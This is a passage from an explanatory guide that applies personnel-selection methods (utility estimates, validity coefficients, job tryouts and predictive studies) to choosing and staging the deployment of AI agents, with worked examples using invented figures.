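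For programmers who earn $100,000 a year, that rule gives an SD_Y of $40,000. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of her applicants, the hires' average score is .80 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. At r = .33, each hire produces about $10,600 more per year than a randomly chosen applicant would. Even if the test costs $500 per applicant, or $1,000 per hire, it pays for itself in about five weeks.

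These figures tend to be too high. Cabrera and Raju describe Boudreau's objection that part of any extra output goes to taxes and costs that rise with production. For an agent, those costs include usage fees and the time people spend reviewing its work.

### Picking the best of ten agents

Suppose a company tests ten agents and deploys the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in performance is 1.54 × r standard deviations, or .51 at r = .33 and .83 at r = .54.

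We can express this in dollars using invented figures. The candidates' completion rates on the company's tasks would average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chosen agent will attempt 20,000 tasks, each worth $30 if completed, and testing costs $400 per agent.

| | r = .33 | r = .54 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in success rate | 2.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Extra tasks completed | 508 | 831 |
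| Value of those tasks | $15,200 | $24,900 |
| Value after $4,000 for testing | $11,200 | $20,900 |

At r = .33, the test pays for itself only if the agent does more than about 5,250 tasks. Companies replace agents often, so a test that would be well worth its cost when hiring an employee may not be worth running on an agent that will be replaced in a month.

The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, a straight-line relation between scores and performance, and ten independent candidates. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents. Scores near a benchmark's ceiling aren't normally distributed, and a line fitted to weak and strong agents together may not hold among the strong ones. Candidates are also often variants of one another. If five of the ten are identical apart from their names, the company is choosing among six, so the 1.54 falls to 1.27 and the gain at r = .33 falls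 from .51 to .42.

The formula also assumes that the employer must hire someone, but a company can decide not to deploy any agent. Suppose only a fifth of all candidates are good enough to deploy. At r = .33, the top scorer of ten has about a 36% chance of being one of them. That is much better than 20%, but the company would still probably be deploying an agent it shouldn't.

### One choice and thousands of copies

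The expected gain of .51 is an average over many choices. An employer who fills 1,000 jobs, each time taking the best of ten applicants, can count on an average gain between about .45 and .57. Some individual hires will do worse than expected and others better.

A company that picks one agent and runs it in 1,000 places makes only one choice. There is about a 30% chance that the agent is worse than the average candidate, and if so, all 1,000 copies are worse. The expected gain per copy equals the employer's gain per hire, but the risk is far greater.

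Copies of an agent also tend to fail at the same time. Suppose the copies do 1,000 tasks a month and fail 10% of them on average. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100 a month, with a standard deviation of 9. But a change in some widely used software could cause failures in every copy at once, so that the outcomes of any two tasks are slightly correlated. A correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of tasks. With a ρ of only .05, the standard deviation rises from 9 to 68, and a bad month could easily have 200 failures.

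Copies of an agent are also poor at checking one another's work because they share the same weaknesses. If an agent misses 10% of faults and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those, 1% of all faults get through. If the reviewer is a copy that misses half of the faults the first agent missed, 5% get through. A company can reduce this risk by having a different model or a person do the review.

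Copying has advantages too. A company that finds a fault in its instructions to an agent can correct it for every copy at once, which is impossible with 1,000 employees. Hunter and Hunter note that better hiring benefits a country less than individual employers' results suggest, because a talented person who takes one job is unavailable for another. That limit matters much less for agents, because one company's choice of an agent leaves it available to others.

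### Rare and severe failures

The money formula measures workers' value by their output, which is reasonable when the worst employee is merely slow. The textbook chapter *Usefulness of Selection Devices* gives the contrasting example of NASA, which spends heavily on selection because one critical error in space could be catastrophic.

Suppose each completed task is worth $20. Agent A completes 95% of its tasks, but one in 10,000 causes $500,000 of damage. Agent B completes 90%, and one in 100,000 causes the same damage. On average, A loses the company $31 per task and B earns it $13. A benchmark would rank A first, and A would have a 95% chance of getting through a 500-task benchmark without a severe failure.

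The validity coefficient wouldn't reveal the problem either. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks barely changes an agent's success rate, so it barely changes the correlation between success rates and benchmark scores. The top scorer could be the most dangerous candidate even if the benchmark had a validity of 1 for average success.

Measuring the rate of rare failures takes a very large number of tasks. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a severe failure, the 95% upper limit on its severe failure rate is about 3/n. A clean record on 500 tasks is consistent with a rate as high as about one in 170. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tasks, all similar to the ones in deployment. A company will usually do better by deliberately testing dangerous situations and denying the agent the permissions it would need to cause severe damage.

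*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring these qualities separately from accuracy. Its twelve metrics cover whether an agent behaves consistently across runs, copes with small disturbances, fails predictably and keeps its errors within bounds. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the study found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a newer agent with a higher score is much more reliable.

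### When the company's tasks differ from the benchmark's

A benchmark average also depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models what happens when a company's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. He compares an AI system to a bridge resting on pylons, which stand for what the system has learned. Between pylons, its answers are guesses, and they are riskier where the pylons are farther apart.

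Suppose half of a bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that tests each span once will therefore give a better result than users experience. In general, the users' average is (1 + CV²) times the benchmark's, where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. If the pylons are placed at random, the ratio is 2. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans but leaves the ratio unchanged, which may be why users keep meeting surprising failures as benchmark scores improve.

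The factor of 2 is a theoretical result that assumes users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. Developers probably put most of their effort into the tasks that users bring most often, which would shrink or reverse the gap. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) states more generally that losses in deployment exceed those on the benchmark when the system is worst at the tasks a company uses it for most.

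Gans recommends that developers report scores for each category of task, so that a company can apply its own weights. To forecast the agent's performance, the company multiplies the agent's score in each category by that category's share of the company's work, then adds the results.

The following example uses invented scores. The benchmark is 80% bug fixes and 20% data migrations, but 60% of the company's tasks are migrations.

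| | Bug fixes | Data migrations | Benchmark average | Company's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Agent B | 78% | 70% | 76% | 73% |

Agent A scores higher on the benchmark, but B would complete 13 percentage points more of the company's work. A is the better choice only for companies where bug fixes make up more than 71% of the tasks. The company could also use the category scores, which aren't visible in the benchmark averages, to assign bug fixes to A and migrations to B, with a forecast completion rate of 78%.

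Gans suggests taking the weights from usage logs. A company that plans to delegate more should instead count the tasks it intends to hand over, and give more weight to those where failure does more harm. If developers publish only an average, Gans would like them to at least add the spread between categories or the score in the weakest ones, and to report tests of rare, serious errors separately.

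Reweighting makes the forecast less precise. If only 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are migrations and the company's forecast depends heavily on them, the margin of error for agent A doubles from about 3 points to 6. Some categories of work may have no score at all. According to the newsletter article *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, even GDPval, the agent benchmark with the broadest coverage, includes only 47.8% of work activities.

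### Job tryouts and staged release

A company could instead watch the candidates do the actual work, which selection psychologists call a job tryout. Schmidt and Hunter describe employers who hire people with little screening, observe them for six to eight months and dismiss those who fall short of a standard set in advance. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of this method at .44.

That seems low for a method that observes the job itself. The figure comes from 20 correlations in a 1972 review, and Hunter and Hunter attribute its low value to noise in supervisors' ratings. They estimate that a tryout would have a validity of about .57 if performance were measured perfectly. But if the same supervisor rated a worker both during the tryout and afterwards, the supervisor's fixed opinion of the worker could have raised the correlation.

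Tryouts are also expensive, because unscreened workers can do costly damage. Schmidt and Hunter add that supervisors dislike firing people, and that many gradually lower their standards to avoid it, which defeats the purpose of the tryout.

The equivalent for an agent is staged release. The company first runs the agent on real tasks without using the results. It then uses each result only after a person approves it, and finally lets the agent work alone on a small but growing share of the tasks. The company can put ten agents through the first stage in the same week, on the same tasks, without having to dismiss anyone afterward.

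A short tryout can be much more informative than a benchmark. Take the ten agents from the earlier example, whose true success rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each does 100 randomly chosen tasks, chance typically moves its result by about 4 points. The tryout results correlate √(25/(25 + 16)), or .78, with the true rates. Choosing the best performer raises the expected success rate by 6 points, which is worth about $36,000 over 20,000 tasks. Human review of all 1,000 tryout tasks at $10 each would leave the company with $26,000, compared with $11,200 from the benchmark.

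This assumes that reviewers judge the work correctly and that neither the agents nor the tasks change afterwards. A company with fewer tasks or more expensive reviewers could use the benchmark to pick three agents and try out only those.

Staged release shares some of the tryout's weaknesses. Once a team has built its routines around an agent, its manager may be as reluctant to withdraw the agent as a supervisor is to dismiss an employee. The company should therefore write down the success rate required for each stage before the agent starts. A hundred tasks are also unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Small early stages limit the damage such a failure can do, but only if the agent's permissions are limited too.

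### How to run a predictive study of agents

A tryout shows a company which agent does its work best, but not whether the company would have picked that agent from benchmark scores. To learn that, it has to turn the tryout into a predictive study, which takes little extra work if the company plans ahead.

A study of whether a benchmark predicts performance at work should begin by specifying the predictor and the criterion in writing. The predictor includes the benchmark version, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. The criterion might be the share of patches that a reviewer accepts after at most 15 minutes of corrections and that still work 60 days later. Researchers who choose these afterwards have too much freedom. With ten benchmarks and five measures of performance, they could calculate 50 correlations, and two or three would probably look statistically significant even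 if none were real.

Next, the company scores every candidate, including those it expects to reject, under the same settings. It keeps all the scores so that anyone can later correct for range restriction.

The organization then draws tasks at random from the work it wants to delegate and assigns them to agents at random, regardless of their scores, so that the most trusted agents don't get the hardest work. It can also have several agents attempt the same task from separate copies of the files, so that no agent gets an easier task than the others, and then use only one of the results.

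The people who rate the work shouldn't know which agent did it or how that agent scored on the test. Removing names may not be enough, since raters can learn to recognize an agent's style. The researchers should therefore ask raters to guess which agent did the work and check how often they are right. A second person should independently rate perhaps a fifth of the work so that the researchers can estimate criterion reliability.

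The report should show separately how well benchmark scores rank agents and how often each agent succeeds at work. For the ranking, it should give the correlation between benchmark scores and performance, with its confidence interval. It should also list each agent's success rate at work next to its benchmark score, by category of task.

With only ten agents, the success rates will be far more useful than the correlation, because an observed correlation of .33 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.38 to .80. Estimating the validity properly would require pooled data from companies that use the same benchmark and criterion.

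### Letting low scorers do real work

The most valuable part of this design is also the hardest to justify to a manager. When the Army Air Forces trained pilot candidates regardless of their test scores during World War II, most of them failed.

Suppose five of the ten agents succeed on 60% of tasks instead of 80%. If each does 100 tasks, the study produces 100 extra failures. At $30 per failure, they cost $3,000 plus the time to redo the work, which is modest for a company planning to delegate 20,000 tasks. The cost could be much higher if a failure reaches a customer or deletes data.

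The company can reduce that risk by having a person approve every piece of work before it takes effect. Raters must then judge what the agent submitted rather than the corrected version, or the reviewers' corrections will make bad agents look better. The company can also give low scorers fewer tasks, as long as it still assigns the tasks at random, but its estimates of their success rates will be less precise.

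Some agents may be too dangerous to include. If the company excludes them for failing a separate safety check, it should say so and report their benchmark scores, because leaving out low scorers narrows the range of scores again. It should also decide in advance what kind of incident would stop the study.

The simplest precaution is to use only tasks whose effects the company can undo, such as changes to a test copy of its software. The measured validity then applies only to reversible work. An agent that does this work well may still be careless with a live database, so the company needs other evidence before giving it access to one.
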